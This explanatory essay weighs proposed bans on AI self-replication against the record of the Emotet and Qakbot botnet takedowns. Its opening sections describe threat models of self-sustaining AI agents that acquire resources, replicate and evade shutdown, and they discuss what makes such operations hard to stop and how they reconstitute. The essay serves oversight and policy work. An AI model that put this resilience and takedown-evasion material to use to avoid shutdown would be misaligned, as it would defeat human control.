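# What Botnet Takedowns Show About Stopping Self-Sustaining AI Operations

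## Botnets, takedowns and the problem of counting AI copies

A botnet is a network of computers that an operator controls remotely through malware, usually without the owners' knowledge. The machines can be office computers, home PCs, routers or cameras, and the largest botnets have included millions of them. Police forces, software companies and security researchers have been dismantling botnets for about two decades. Some of the networks they attacked stayed down, but others were soon running again.

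Scientists and campaign groups have proposed that governments prohibit AI systems from copying themselves, because a system that spreads on its own could escape human control. Such a rule could be based on copy count, meaning the number of instances of a program or AI system running at one time. It could also be based on takedown resilience, meaning how well an operation survives or recovers from an organised attempt to stop it. Botnets are probably the closest existing comparison, because people have tried publicly and repeatedly to stop software that runs in very many places at once.

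### The parts of a botnet and the money in it

In most botnets, the operator sends instructions to the infected machines from a command server (also called a command-and-control, or C2, server). The malware on each machine typically finds that server by looking up a domain name, as a browser does to find a website. Some botnets are instead peer-to-peer, meaning the machines pass commands to one another without a central server.

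Botnets depend on fairly ordinary commercial services. The operator needs hosting for command servers, domain names from a registrar (a company that sells and administers them), and a way to pay for both. Reputable hosting companies cut customers off after abuse complaints, but sellers of bulletproof hosting promise to ignore both these complaints and police requests.

Botnet operators earn money in several ways. Rustock's operators used roughly a million machines to send spam. The Gameover Zeus group stole from bank accounts and spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. ZeroAccess's operators mined Bitcoin on other people's computers and faked clicks on advertisements. BredoLab's operators leased out parts of their network. Mariposa's operators sold access to infected machines and laundered the proceeds of stolen bank logins through money mules, people who pass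 stolen funds along for a fee. A botnet can therefore have customers and suppliers as well as victims, and quite a few people may lose income when it goes down.

The problem of counting copies predates AI. Reports on a botnet nearly always lead with its size, but that figure is less certain than it looks. Researchers have defined size in different ways, partly because operators can clone machines' identities or temporarily move machines from one network to another, and partly because researchers can't see all of the network.

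### What defenders do in a takedown

A takedown is a coordinated action by police, companies or both to cut an operation off from what it needs to run. Defenders combine a few basic actions.

In a server seizure, police take control of the command servers, or a hosting company disconnects them, so instructions stop flowing. In a domain seizure, the operator loses the domain names that the malware looks up, through a court order or a cooperative registrar, and so can't point those names to a spare server. Sinkholing redirects the infected machines' traffic to servers run by defenders, which cuts off the operator and lets the defenders see which machines are connecting and warn their owners.

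None of these actions removes the malware from the infected machines. That clean-up is a separate job, and it is legally delicate because the machines belong to the victims. Arrests remove the people who know how to run the operation, if they are somewhere police can reach.

Reconstitution is the rebuilding of an operation after a takedown. An operator who is still free may attempt it, so successful seizures alone do not show that the takedown worked.

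### How the proposed bans on replication read

The most cited AI text comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of red lines, or things no AI system should do or be able to do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as making exact copies. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*,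 the participants presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials responded with enthusiasm.

A year later nine members of a World Economic Forum council, including Russell, drew up a shorter version. Their *AI red lines* (2025) states that "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves", because self-replication undermines human control and can amplify harm, "particularly if AI systems evade shutdown ...". They wrote that a good red line should prohibit behaviour that is "well-defined and measurable", and conceded that several of their own lines fall short of their criteria, giving defamation, discrimination and advice on weapons of mass destruction as examples. They did not include replication among these, so they may have considered it clear enough. They added that listing a line did not mean they wanted it in regulation.

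The third text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), has the most signatures, with more than 300 prominent figures signed on. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the call, which urges governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026. One of its example red lines would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

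The wordings are close, but they prohibit different things. The World Economic Forum text prohibits a system from making copies of itself. The IDAIS statement and the Global Call prohibit the ability to do so, which means a system could breach them without ever having copied itself. The texts also differ on the human role. The IDAIS statement refers to human approval and the Global Call to human authorisation, while the World Economic Forum text uses only the word "autonomously".

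### Why very many copies are normal

All of these sentences are hard to apply to an ordinary AI service. A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters. To serve customers, a provider loads that file onto many machines, often in several data centres. Scheduling software starts more instances when demand rises and shuts them down when it falls, without an engineer approving each start.

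*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model with surrounding software that lets it plan, act and observe the result in a loop. Organisations already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code, and Reid and colleagues expect agents from different companies to interact more and more. An agent with a large task can start other agents to do parts of it, often on the same model. In a literal sense, this is an AI system creating copies of itself, but it is also a selling point of these products.

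The number of AI copies depends on what counts as a copy. Suppose a provider has loaded one model onto 1,000 machines, and each machine handles 50 conversations at once. That is one AI system if the rule refers to the model, 1,000 copies if it refers to the loaded file, and 50,000 if it refers to the running agent. A threshold of, say, 10,000 copies would apply to this provider only under the last definition.

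The drafters presumably intended human approval to distinguish the dangerous case from the ordinary one, but I doubt it can without much more detail.

 

An engineer who sets up scaling software approves a rule once, and the software then starts thousands of copies under it. If that standing approval is enough, a person who launches an agent with the instruction to spread has also given explicit approval, and the red line does not apply. If each copy needs its own approval, most commercial AI services cross the line every day. It is also unclear whose approval counts, since a criminal operator is human too.

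A drafter can repair some of this, for instance by exempting copies that stay on machines the developer or its customer controls. But the rule then starts to depend more on control than on copying. Reid and colleagues similarly sort multi-agent systems by who can govern them rather than by how many agents there are. Under singular governance, one organisation "has unilateral reach over the whole". Under federated governance, several organisations share a set of rules, and none of them can act on everything. In open environments, agents run over public infrastructure with no central authority. A company could have a huge fleet under singular governance and a handful of agents in open environments.

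### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have both lowered the formal status of replication in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has treated replication. The policy groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and replication was at first one of the abilities that would trigger the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reclassified it in version 2.0 (2024) as a "checkpoint", which does not require ASL-3, and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in version 3.0 (2026).

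OpenAI used to include replication in a category called Model Autonomy, which it split in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, so OpenAI measures it for each covered release and may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became a Research Category, an area for further study, and the only response OpenAI lists for it is to make it a Tracked Category. Air and colleagues note that replication is therefore no longer a condition for release.

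OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models (the worked-out accounts of how the ability would lead to harm) were not yet mature enough. A Tracked Category has to meet five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these replication fails. It may be measurability, because OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a demonstration that a model can copy itself is only a loose measure of that potential.

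A model that only copies itself would also not meet OpenAI's definition. It must be able to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations" and to commit illegal activities that add up to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

These classifications may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after a new model, Astra, had come near the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still assessed the model under the Preparedness Framework and linked to its announcement of the 2025 version.

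### Takedown resilience as the rival marker

The rival suggestion is to leave the number of copies aside and ask whether anyone could stop the operation. Several organisations have already published parts of this idea. Next to the line on replication, the Global Call's organisers list a "termination principle" against systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control by the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a threat it named rogue replication, in which, as Air and colleagues summarise it, autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

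The worrying case on this view is a self-sustaining AI operation, in which one or more AI agents obtain their own money and computing power and keep running without a human sponsor. A hundred thousand agents on one company's cloud account have a shared dependency, meaning a single thing whose loss stops many copies at once. An administrator can stop them all by closing the account. Thirty agents with no shared dependency could be harder to stop. But an operation's resilience is difficult to observe before somebody tries to stop it, whereas copies can at least in principle be counted.

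Whether the botnet record favours either marker depends on some fairly concrete questions:

- Did larger botnets prove harder to take down than smaller ones, or did size have little to do with it?
- Which losses kept an operation down: servers, domains, infected machines, money or people?
- Where an operation had a shared dependency, who was in a position to cut it, and under what legal power?
- How long did reconstitution take, and what had the defenders left behind for the operator to rebuild from?
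- Could defenders have judged an operation's resilience beforehand, or did they learn it only from the attempt?
- How much carries over to AI systems, which need far more computing power than malware does, and some of which run on open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run?

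## Emotet: taken over in January 2021 and rebuilt within the year

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. Police in eight countries took control of it in January 2021, but it was running again by November. Police, journalists and security companies documented both the takedown and the return, so it is fairly clear what the operators lost and what they kept.

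### What the operators sold

Emotet began in 2014 as a banking trojan, malware that poses as something harmless and steals bank details. Its operators emailed Word documents that looked like invoices, shipping notices or, later, information about Covid-19. The documents asked readers to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document, and doing so let Emotet infect the computer.

*Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Emotet's operators turned to distributing other groups' malware around 2017. Customers paid to have their programs installed on computers Emotet had already infected. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint statement with Europol, names TrickBot, another large botnet, and Ryuk, a strain of ransomware, as two of the beneficiaries.

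In 2017 an Emotet infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The district called its local FBI office, which led to the American investigation.

### Several hundred servers and three at the centre

The operators ran Emotet from several hundred servers around the world. Some managed the infected computers, some spread the malware to new ones, some served paying customers, and some were there to make the network harder to take down. The operators typically distributed the malware from ordinary websites they had broken into without the owners noticing.

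The size of this network depends on which servers are counted. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) that it and its partners took down at least 700. Roman Hüssy, who runs a public tracker of botnet controllers, told Krebs on Security (2021) that about 98 Emotet control servers were active just before the takedown. The higher figure probably includes distribution servers and other machines that his tracker did not list.

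The Dutch police counted only three primary servers, two of them in the Netherlands. The infected computers all depended on this small central tier, even though Emotet's infrastructure looked widely scattered, and police could reach most of the tier under Dutch law.

The National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping the infrastructure to find that tier. Cryptolaemus, a group of security researchers who tracked Emotet and published their findings, helped with the mapping.

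The British investigators also analysed the group's accounts and found that they had moved $10.5 million over two years on a single virtual currency platform. In the same period, the group spent almost $500,000 on maintaining its infrastructure. The $10.5 million may not all have been profit, and the group may have moved money elsewhere too, but maintenance was clearly a small expense compared with the amount moved. Payment and registration details helped the agency connect servers to people.

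### The action of 26 January 2021

The eight countries were the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Ukraine. The U.S. Department of Justice also credited Sweden with helping. Europol and Eurojust coordinated the work, though neither agency can seize a server or arrest anyone. Europol, the EU's police agency, pools intelligence and helps national forces agree on a plan. Eurojust does similar work for prosecutors and judges, who issue the orders and need evidence from one country to be accepted in another. So seven of the eight countries took part with both a police force and a prosecution service or court, while Canada listed only its police.

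The Dutch police said that the countries had to act at the same time, both to dismantle the network and to prevent it from being rebuilt. Emotet's operators could send updates to every infected computer, so if one country had acted alone, the operators could presumably have used servers elsewhere to move the computers out of its reach.

Before the takeover, police outside the US, working with the FBI, lawfully gained access to Emotet's servers and extracted the addresses of infected computers. Their list runs up to 17 January, so they probably had access for at least several days before they acted.

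On or about 26 January, the police replaced the Emotet malware on those servers with a file of their own, according to an FBI affidavit quoted by Malwarebytes researchers Hasherezade and Segura (2021). Emotet regularly checked for updates, so the infected computers downloaded the police file without their owners doing anything, and then contacted police servers instead of the operators'. The police had sinkholed the botnet through its own update system, an approach Eurojust called "unique and new".

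Police also used more familiar takedown methods on or around the same day. German authorities seized 17 servers. Ukrainian officers searched properties and filmed themselves collecting cash, computers and what looked like bars of gold or silver. Hüssy's list of active control servers fell from 98 to 20, and police may already have controlled some of those 20.

The FBI also told more than 20 American hosting providers that they were hosting compromised addresses, and its attachés passed similar notices to authorities in more than 50 countries. Computer Emergency Response Teams (CERTs), the national bodies that handle security incidents, received information on victims in order to warn them. Austria's team was still helping with the clean-up in mid-March, according to nic.at's *CERT.at provides support after Emotet takedown* (2021).

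### The uninstall of 25 April

The file that police sent out in January also contained a routine to remove Emotet, set to run on 25 April 2021. Researchers who first examined the code misread the date as 25 March, because the program numbers months from zero.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, led this clean-up. Europol told SearchSecurity that it was not involved (*Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*). The BKA left the disabled malware on people's computers for three months to collect evidence from the infected systems and to identify them so their owners could clean them up fully.

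The police file removed Emotet but left any malware that Emotet's customers had installed, including TrickBot. A company that had Emotet in January could therefore be free of it in May and still have a ransomware group's tools on its network.

The Department of Justice stressed that foreign officers had replaced the file on servers in their own jurisdiction, and that the operation did not extend to information belonging to the computers' owners. American agencies have since used court warrants to clean computers remotely, as in the Qakbot case.

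### How many computers the operators lost

The best-known figure for Emotet's size is about 1.6 million computers, including over 45,000 in the United States. It is a count of internet addresses that appeared to belong to infected machines at some point between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, so it includes computers that were cleaned before the period ended. The number of addresses also may not match the number of computers, because one machine can use several addresses over nine months and many machines in an office can share one.

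The figures from the clean-up are lower and inconsistent. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported that roughly one million computers were removing the malware. The BKA said on 16 April that it had redirected "more than 50,000 IT systems" to its own servers. Machines that owners or antivirus products had cleaned since January may account for part of the gap, but they can hardly explain a twentyfold difference.

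The number of successful removals is even less certain. In Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices*, Jérôme Segura of Malwarebytes said that police would know how many computers had collected the update, but that the uninstall routine may not have run on all of them.

If the lower figure is right, Emotet was a much smaller network at the time of the takedown than the headlines suggested. But whether the operators had 50,000 live machines that week or a million, they lost control of essentially all of them at once, because the machines took their updates and instructions from servers that police now held.

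### The people who were still free

Police did not have most of the operators in custody. The National Police of Ukraine said they had identified two Ukrainian citizens who kept the infrastructure running, and Boyarchuk and colleagues write that Ukrainian officers apprehended both. Sources close to the investigation told Krebs on Security that several people had been arrested in Europe. But investigators and researchers widely believed that the core of the group worked from Russia, where none of the participating police forces could make arrests.

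In March 2021, Trend Micro predicted that senior Emotet members still at large would look for a trusted partner, "possibly Trickbot", buy part of that partner's botnet and start again (Trend Micro, 2021). A month later, Mariya Grozdanova, an analyst at the security company Redscan, told Duo that operators who had escaped arrest probably still had copies of the stolen data that police had seized.

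By then Emotet's main operator was already working for Conti, a Russian ransomware group. The evidence comes from Conti's internal chat logs, which a Ukrainian researcher leaked in February 2022 after the group declared support for Russia's invasion. Haas's *Phishing Takeaways from the Conti Ransomware Leaks* identifies a participant called Veron as the operator. On 24 February 2021, less than a month after the takedown, one Conti member asked whether Veron was working yet. Another replied that he would start in March, and he was active in the chats from early that month. The identification rests on aliases, but his later messages also match Emotet's behaviour. On 23 November he discussed a new way to deliver malware, and within a week Emotet's emails were using it.

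So the operator had found colleagues and an employer about seven weeks before the uninstall routine ran. A count of working Emotet copies in May 2021 would have been close to zero, and anyone who judged the threat by that count would have thought it was over.

### How Emotet came back

On Sunday 14 November 2021, a little under ten months after the takedown, security researchers noticed TrickBot botnets delivering an unfamiliar file to computers that TrickBot had already infected. cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021) puts the first sighting at 9:26 pm and concludes with high confidence that the file was a new version of Emotet, compiled just before its release. The next day, Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, found new Emotet emails, the first he had seen since January.

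TrickBot was now installing Emotet, reversing an older arrangement in which Emotet had for years installed TrickBot on its victims' computers for a fee. Cryptolaemus told The Record that the two groups had done this before and that it had expected Emotet to return this way (*Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021).

TrickBot could help because its own takedown had failed. In October 2020 Microsoft and other companies attacked its servers, and US government hackers separately disrupted it around the same time. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, report that the companies took down 94% of TrickBot's core servers. They also counted more than 140,000 new TrickBot victims over the following 11 months. Emotet may have installed some of the TrickBot infections that survived, since the April clean-up did not remove TrickBot.

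The rebuilding also depended on demand for Emotet. It had been an important source of access for ransomware groups, and its competitors had not fully replaced it. According to the intelligence company AdvIntel, as relayed by Binary Defense, former members of the Ryuk group persuaded Emotet's former operators to return. Conti's chat logs confirm that the two groups worked together but leave some doubt about who proposed the comeback. The takedown had removed Emotet's servers and infected computers, but the operators still had their code, skills and customers, and they replaced what they had lost.

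### How large the rebuilt botnet became

Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, can see botnet traffic that crosses Lumen's network. Its *Emotet Redux* (2022) found a steady set of new command servers from November 2021 but few infected computers until mid-January 2022. By early March, the lab had counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries.

| Measure | Before the takedown | After the return |
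|---|---|---|
| Infected computers over a period | About 1.6 million, April 2020 to January 2021 (U.S. Department of Justice) | About 130,000, November 2021 to early March 2022 (Black Lotus Labs) |
| Infected computers on one day | About 40,000 on average, 2019 (Black Lotus Labs) | 6,435 in early March 2022, after a sudden drop (Black Lotus Labs) |
| Command servers | More than 300 in May 2019 (Black Lotus Labs) | About 200 over roughly four months (Black Lotus Labs) |
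| Volume of activity | Level of January 2021 (Ladutska and colleagues) | At least half that level in late 2021 (Ladutska and colleagues) |

In the first row, Emotet appears to have recovered about 8% of its former size, but the earlier period was more than twice as long, and police took their figure from Emotet's own servers while Black Lotus Labs could count only the machines it saw on the network. Per month, the new botnet added or held perhaps a fifth as many machines as the old one. In the last row, the recovery appears to be half or more, because Check Point measured activity, and a botnet can send a lot of spam from a fairly small number of machines.

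The rebuilt Emotet was smaller in all four rows, but it was still dangerous. From December 2021 it sometimes installed Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that Conti used to explore a victim's network before deploying ransomware. Intel 471 compared Emotet's spam campaigns with Conti's attacks between December 2021 and March 2022 and concluded with high confidence that the people Emotet targeted went into a pool of potential Conti victims. The botnet's reduction to a tenth of its former size made little difference to a hospital or manufacturer in that pool.

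Emotet's operators also no longer needed TrickBot, the botnet that had revived theirs. According to Krebs on Security (2022), the Conti chats show that TrickBot had effectively shut down by early 2022, while Emotet was growing. Emotet had used TrickBot's infected machines to get started again, so closing TrickBot at that stage would have come too late to stop the comeback.

### Why it faded

A change Microsoft made to Office most likely stopped the rebuilt Emotet, which police never took down a second time. For years Emotet had relied on people enabling macros in emailed documents. Early in 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block macros by default in files from the internet. It began to do so in April, withdrew the change after users complained, and reintroduced it at the end of July.

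WeLiveSecurity (2023), the research blog of the security company ESET, reports that Emotet infections fell sharply when Microsoft blocked macros and that the botnet showed no significant activity that summer. The operators then tried other kinds of attachment. In March 2023, after a break of some months, they ran three small campaigns in quick succession, each with a slightly different method. The first still relied on the blocked macros. ESET saw no activity from the botnet after early April 2023.

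ESET thinks Emotet most probably went quiet because its operators failed to find anything that worked as well as macros. ESET also considered it possible that this was one of Emotet's long breaks, like the one in summer 2019, or that the botnet had new owners. It could not confirm a rumour that someone had bought part of the botnet in January 2023, but a new version from about that time contained what looked like a tool for a programmer who did not fully understand the code.

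If ESET's main explanation is correct, Emotet depended more fundamentally on a supply of new victims than on its command servers. The operators could rent or steal more servers, but they could not change a default setting in Microsoft's software. Microsoft could change that setting without a warrant and without knowing who or where the operators were. The change did nothing for computers already infected, however, and it came about eighteen months after police first cut the botnet off.

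## Qakbot: infected computers freed in August 2023, operators at large

Qakbot was a botnet whose operators, like Emotet's, sold ransomware groups a way into infected computers. In August 2023 the FBI took control of it and sent the infected machines a command to remove the malware. There is no sign that Qakbot regained its former size, but American prosecutors allege that its leader was still collecting ransom money in January 2025.

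### A share of each ransom

Criminals first used Qakbot in about 2008 to steal banking details. Its operators later turned it into a loader, malware that mainly installs other malware, and spread it through spam emails with malicious attachments or links. In the first half of 2023, the security company ReliaQuest found Qakbot in 30% of the intrusions it observed, more than any other loader, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five Cyber-Attacks Powered by Just Three Malware Loaders*.

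The operators let ransomware groups into infected networks and took a percentage of what the victims paid. An FBI agent gave examples in the Justice Department's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023), using chats and a payment ledger from an administrator's computer. In most of these examples, the rate was 10%. When a New York law firm paid 15.6 bitcoin in October 2022, Qakbot's side received 1.56. Some shares were much larger. A partner deducted 12% from 143.5 bitcoin that came from the ransomware group Black Basta and halved the rest, so a Qakbot administrator received 63.14 bitcoin, 44% of the total.

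Martin Estrada, the US attorney whose office ran the case, linked Qakbot to 40 ransomware attacks over 18 months (Krebs on Security, 2023). The botnet had hundreds of thousands of infected machines, so very few of them can have led to a ransom. The operators' income therefore depended on a fairly small number of good targets.

### Three tiers of servers

In an affidavit for the Justice Department (2023), an FBI agent described three tiers of servers. The lowest tier was made up of infected computers that the operators also used as relays, so part of the botnet's infrastructure belonged to its victims. The relays passed encrypted messages to a middle tier of rented servers, which passed them to a single server at the top. The operators, or customers who had bought access, used the top server to send instructions to the infected machines.

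All of Qakbot's traffic led to one server, and all of its messages depended on encryption keys that the operators held. Both were shared dependencies, and the FBI used the keys. The relays had made Qakbot look dispersed, much as Emotet's hundreds of servers did.

The operators also rented eight servers from four American hosting companies. According to the Justice Department's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023), they used some to check whether antivirus products would detect their malware and others to store email stolen from victims.

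### The operation of August 2023

By the summer of 2023 the FBI had access to much of this infrastructure, including the computers that Qakbot's administrators worked on. It had the encryption keys, the operators' chats and details of their cryptocurrency wallets. The Justice Department redacted the details of how the FBI got in.

A federal court in Los Angeles issued a warrant on 21 August covering infected computers in the United States. On 23 August it issued two more, one for data on the eight servers and one for 20 cryptocurrency wallets. The operation began on 25 August, according to the Justice Department's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*.

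The FBI's plan used Qakbot's own commands:

1. The FBI told the relay computers to replace the operators' relay software with a version that the FBI had written. This version had a new encryption key, so the operators could no longer communicate with the relays.
2. The FBI told the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the operators' rented servers, which sinkholed the botnet.
3. The other infected machines, which tried to make contact every one to four minutes, reached the FBI server, and it told them to download an uninstaller.

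Police had waited three months between taking over Emotet and uninstalling it. With Qakbot, the FBI combined the two steps, so a computer that was switched on could presumably be free of the malware soon after the FBI took over the relay it connected to.

Officials announced the operation on 29 August. France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia had taken part, and the authorities had seized 52 servers. The FBI expected this to "permanently dismantle" the botnet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI-Led Operation Duck Hunt Shuts Down QakBot Malware*.

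### How many computers were identified, and how many cleaned

The FBI identified about 700,000 infected computers worldwide, over 200,000 of them in the United States. This is the best-known figure, and it is easy to mistake for the number the FBI cleaned. It is based on internet addresses that showed an active infection at some point between September 2022 and 15 June 2023, so, like Emotet's 1.6 million, it probably overstates how many computers were infected at once. The American figure is closer to the number infected at once, because the FBI agent wrote that those 200,000 computers appeared to be infected at the time.

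The number of computers cleaned was apparently much smaller. Krebs on Security reported on 29 August that the operation had removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of Windows computers. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, published the same day, said the malware was being deleted but gave no count of removals.

If the Krebs figure is right, the FBI had cleaned at most about one in seven of the computers it had identified. That share probably understates the operation's success, because many of the 700,000 computers had likely been repaired or replaced by late August, and removals may have continued after the first four days. A computer also had to be online during the operation to receive the uninstaller, and the US warrant allowed 14 days. Computers that missed the uninstaller were probably out of the operators' reach anyway, because the operators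 had lost their relays.

Neither figure measures how many computers were free of all malware. The FBI agent stated that the uninstaller would not remove anything else that had arrived through Qakbot, including ransomware and programs that steal financial passwords. The Justice Department did not estimate how many machines still had such software. A narrow uninstaller is easier to test and to justify to a judge, but this one left owners with much of the clean-up that Emotet's victims had faced.

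The authorities relied on warnings for the rest. They recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials and shared them with two websites where people can check whether theirs are included. Shadowserver, a non-profit group that tracks malware, sent data on past infections to 201 national response teams.

### A warrant to change victims' computers

American magistrate judges can normally issue search warrants only for property in their own district. But in certain hacking cases, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge authorise a remote search of all the damaged computers if they are spread over five or more districts. For Qakbot, the FBI agent named ten districts and argued that the malware had damaged the computers by impairing their data and programs.

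The FBI has also used this rule for other botnets. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, Newman applied for a warrant to search computers infected with Emotet. The Justice Department used an affidavit of the same title for routers in the KV Botnet, which state-sponsored hackers had built from home and small-office equipment.

The rule covers searches and does not mention deletion. As the Justice Department quoted it in another case, a judge may authorise officers "to search electronic storage media and to seize or copy electronically stored information". The Qakbot affidavit follows this wording closely. It presents the FBI's relay software as a way to communicate with and search the computers, and ties the uninstaller to collecting the addresses needed to tell whether a machine was still under criminal control.

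The Justice Department's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) allows officers to take encryption keys, server lists and internet addresses. It prohibits changes to how the computers work, except as the affidavit provides. The authority to remove the malware, a main purpose of the operation, therefore rests on an exception in a search warrant.

The privacy objection is that the FBI entered victims' computers. The victims were not suspects, could not contest the warrant application before the judge granted it, and would learn of the search only afterwards. A single judge allowed the FBI to run its own software on perhaps 200,000 private machines. Someone who trusts the FBI with this uninstaller might still worry about what a later warrant of the same kind would permit.

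The FBI agent answered part of this objection in the affidavit, which said that the two files would not collect the contents of anyone's computer and that the FBI server would record only addresses and routing information, which the FBI needed to notify owners. The FBI had tested both files extensively and reviewed their source code. The judge allowed the FBI to delay notice for 30 days because telling owners immediately would probably have alerted the administrators, who could have destroyed evidence or fled.

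This is a fairly strong answer to concerns about the contents of people's computers. It is weaker on the risk of mistakes, because the FBI tested its own software and the affidavit mentions no outside review. Consent would have been difficult to get, because owners typically didn't know their computers were infected, and asking hundreds of thousands of them would have taken far longer than the operators needed to react. Lawmakers could keep the power and still require an independent test of the software or a published count of the machines it changed.

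The warrant also covered only computers in the United States, but the FBI intended infected computers worldwide to download the uninstaller. The six partner countries may have authorised this on their own territory. The affidavit does not explain the legal basis for sending the uninstaller to computers anywhere else.

### Money seized without an arrest

The Justice Department announced that it had seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. It also said that Qakbot's administrators had received fees on about $58 million in ransoms that victims paid between October 2021 and April 2023. The $58 million is the ransom total, not the administrators' income.

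At the usual 10%, those fees would have been about $6 million. The highest rate in the FBI's examples was about 48%, on a ransom of roughly $100,000 that a company paid to the Conti ransomware group. At that rate, the fees would have been about $28 million. The seizure was only 15% of the ransoms, but it was probably at least 30% of what the operators received and may have been more than their entire share.

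The FBI could take much of this money without anyone's help. It had found wallet details on an administrator's computer, in a file named "license.txt" stored among Windows update files. With a warrant, it could move that money to government wallets online.

About $4 million was in stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar, and took longer to obtain. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), the government froze one group of these tokens on 25 August 2023 but received the equivalent amount only after a second warrant in July 2024. Companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them, so they presumably cooperated.

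The complaint, filed on 22 May 2025, is a civil suit against the money, with "Virtual Currency and $2,061,517.68 in U.S. Currency" as the named defendants. Prosecutors can win such a case without convicting anyone, which is useful when the owner is in a country that will not extradite him. They want to use the money to compensate victims.

By then, the seized assets were worth more than $24 million. Most of the increase came from the rise in Bitcoin's price. The 2023 seizures included about 170 bitcoin, worth roughly $26,000 each at the time. A seizure in April 2025 added only about 31 bitcoin and $700,000 in stablecoins.

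### What the operators did next

In August 2023 the Justice Department would not say whether it had arrested or questioned anyone. That December, Microsoft reported a small phishing campaign that delivered a new version of Qakbot to the hospitality industry. So less than four months after the takedown, someone still had the code and was developing it.

Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow, was publicly named as Qakbot's alleged leader in May 2025. A grand jury had charged him with two counts of conspiracy. According to the Justice Department's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*, he was believed to be in Russia and was not in custody. The charges have not gone to trial.

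The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2025) describes a way of breaking into companies without a botnet. Gallyamov and his partners allegedly signed employees up for so many mailing lists that their inboxes overflowed. They then contacted them, posing as IT staff fixing the problem, and tricked them into running malicious code or otherwise giving access. As before, the group passed this access to ransomware groups for a share of the ransom.

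Prosecutors allege that Gallyamov received 19.8 bitcoin on 17 January 2025 from a Black Basta ransomware attack on a Pennsylvania technology company, and 9.4 bitcoin a week later from a Cactus ransomware attack on a Maryland insurer. The two payments were worth roughly $3 million at the time. Prosecutors trace each ransom they list from earlier years to a Qakbot infection, but the indictment mentions no such infection for these two.

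It also lists no payments between March 2023 and January 2025. The group may have earned little during those 22 months. But the FBI could probably no longer see what was on the administrators' computers after the takedown, so it may have missed some payments.

Without an arrest, the indictment mainly limits where Gallyamov can safely travel. The seizures affected him more directly. In April 2025, the FBI took 31 bitcoin from him, slightly more than the two January payments combined, so he may have kept little of that money.

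Evidence of Qakbot activity in 2026 is thin. CircleID's *QakBot Named a 2026 Top Malware Threat* reports that the security company CloudSEK included Qakbot in a list of 15 threats for the year, but being listed does not show that the botnet is running. The article's traffic sample shows 15 internet addresses contacting 18 domains associated with Qakbot between late December 2025 and late January 2026. Criminals had compromised some of the domains rather than registering them, so part of that traffic could be innocent.

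### Whether the takedown failed

The FBI predicted that Qakbot's end would be permanent, and for the botnet that prediction has held up. Emotet was back within ten months of its takedown. Three years after its own takedown, Qakbot has not returned on a comparable scale, even though its alleged leader was free and still had paying partners.

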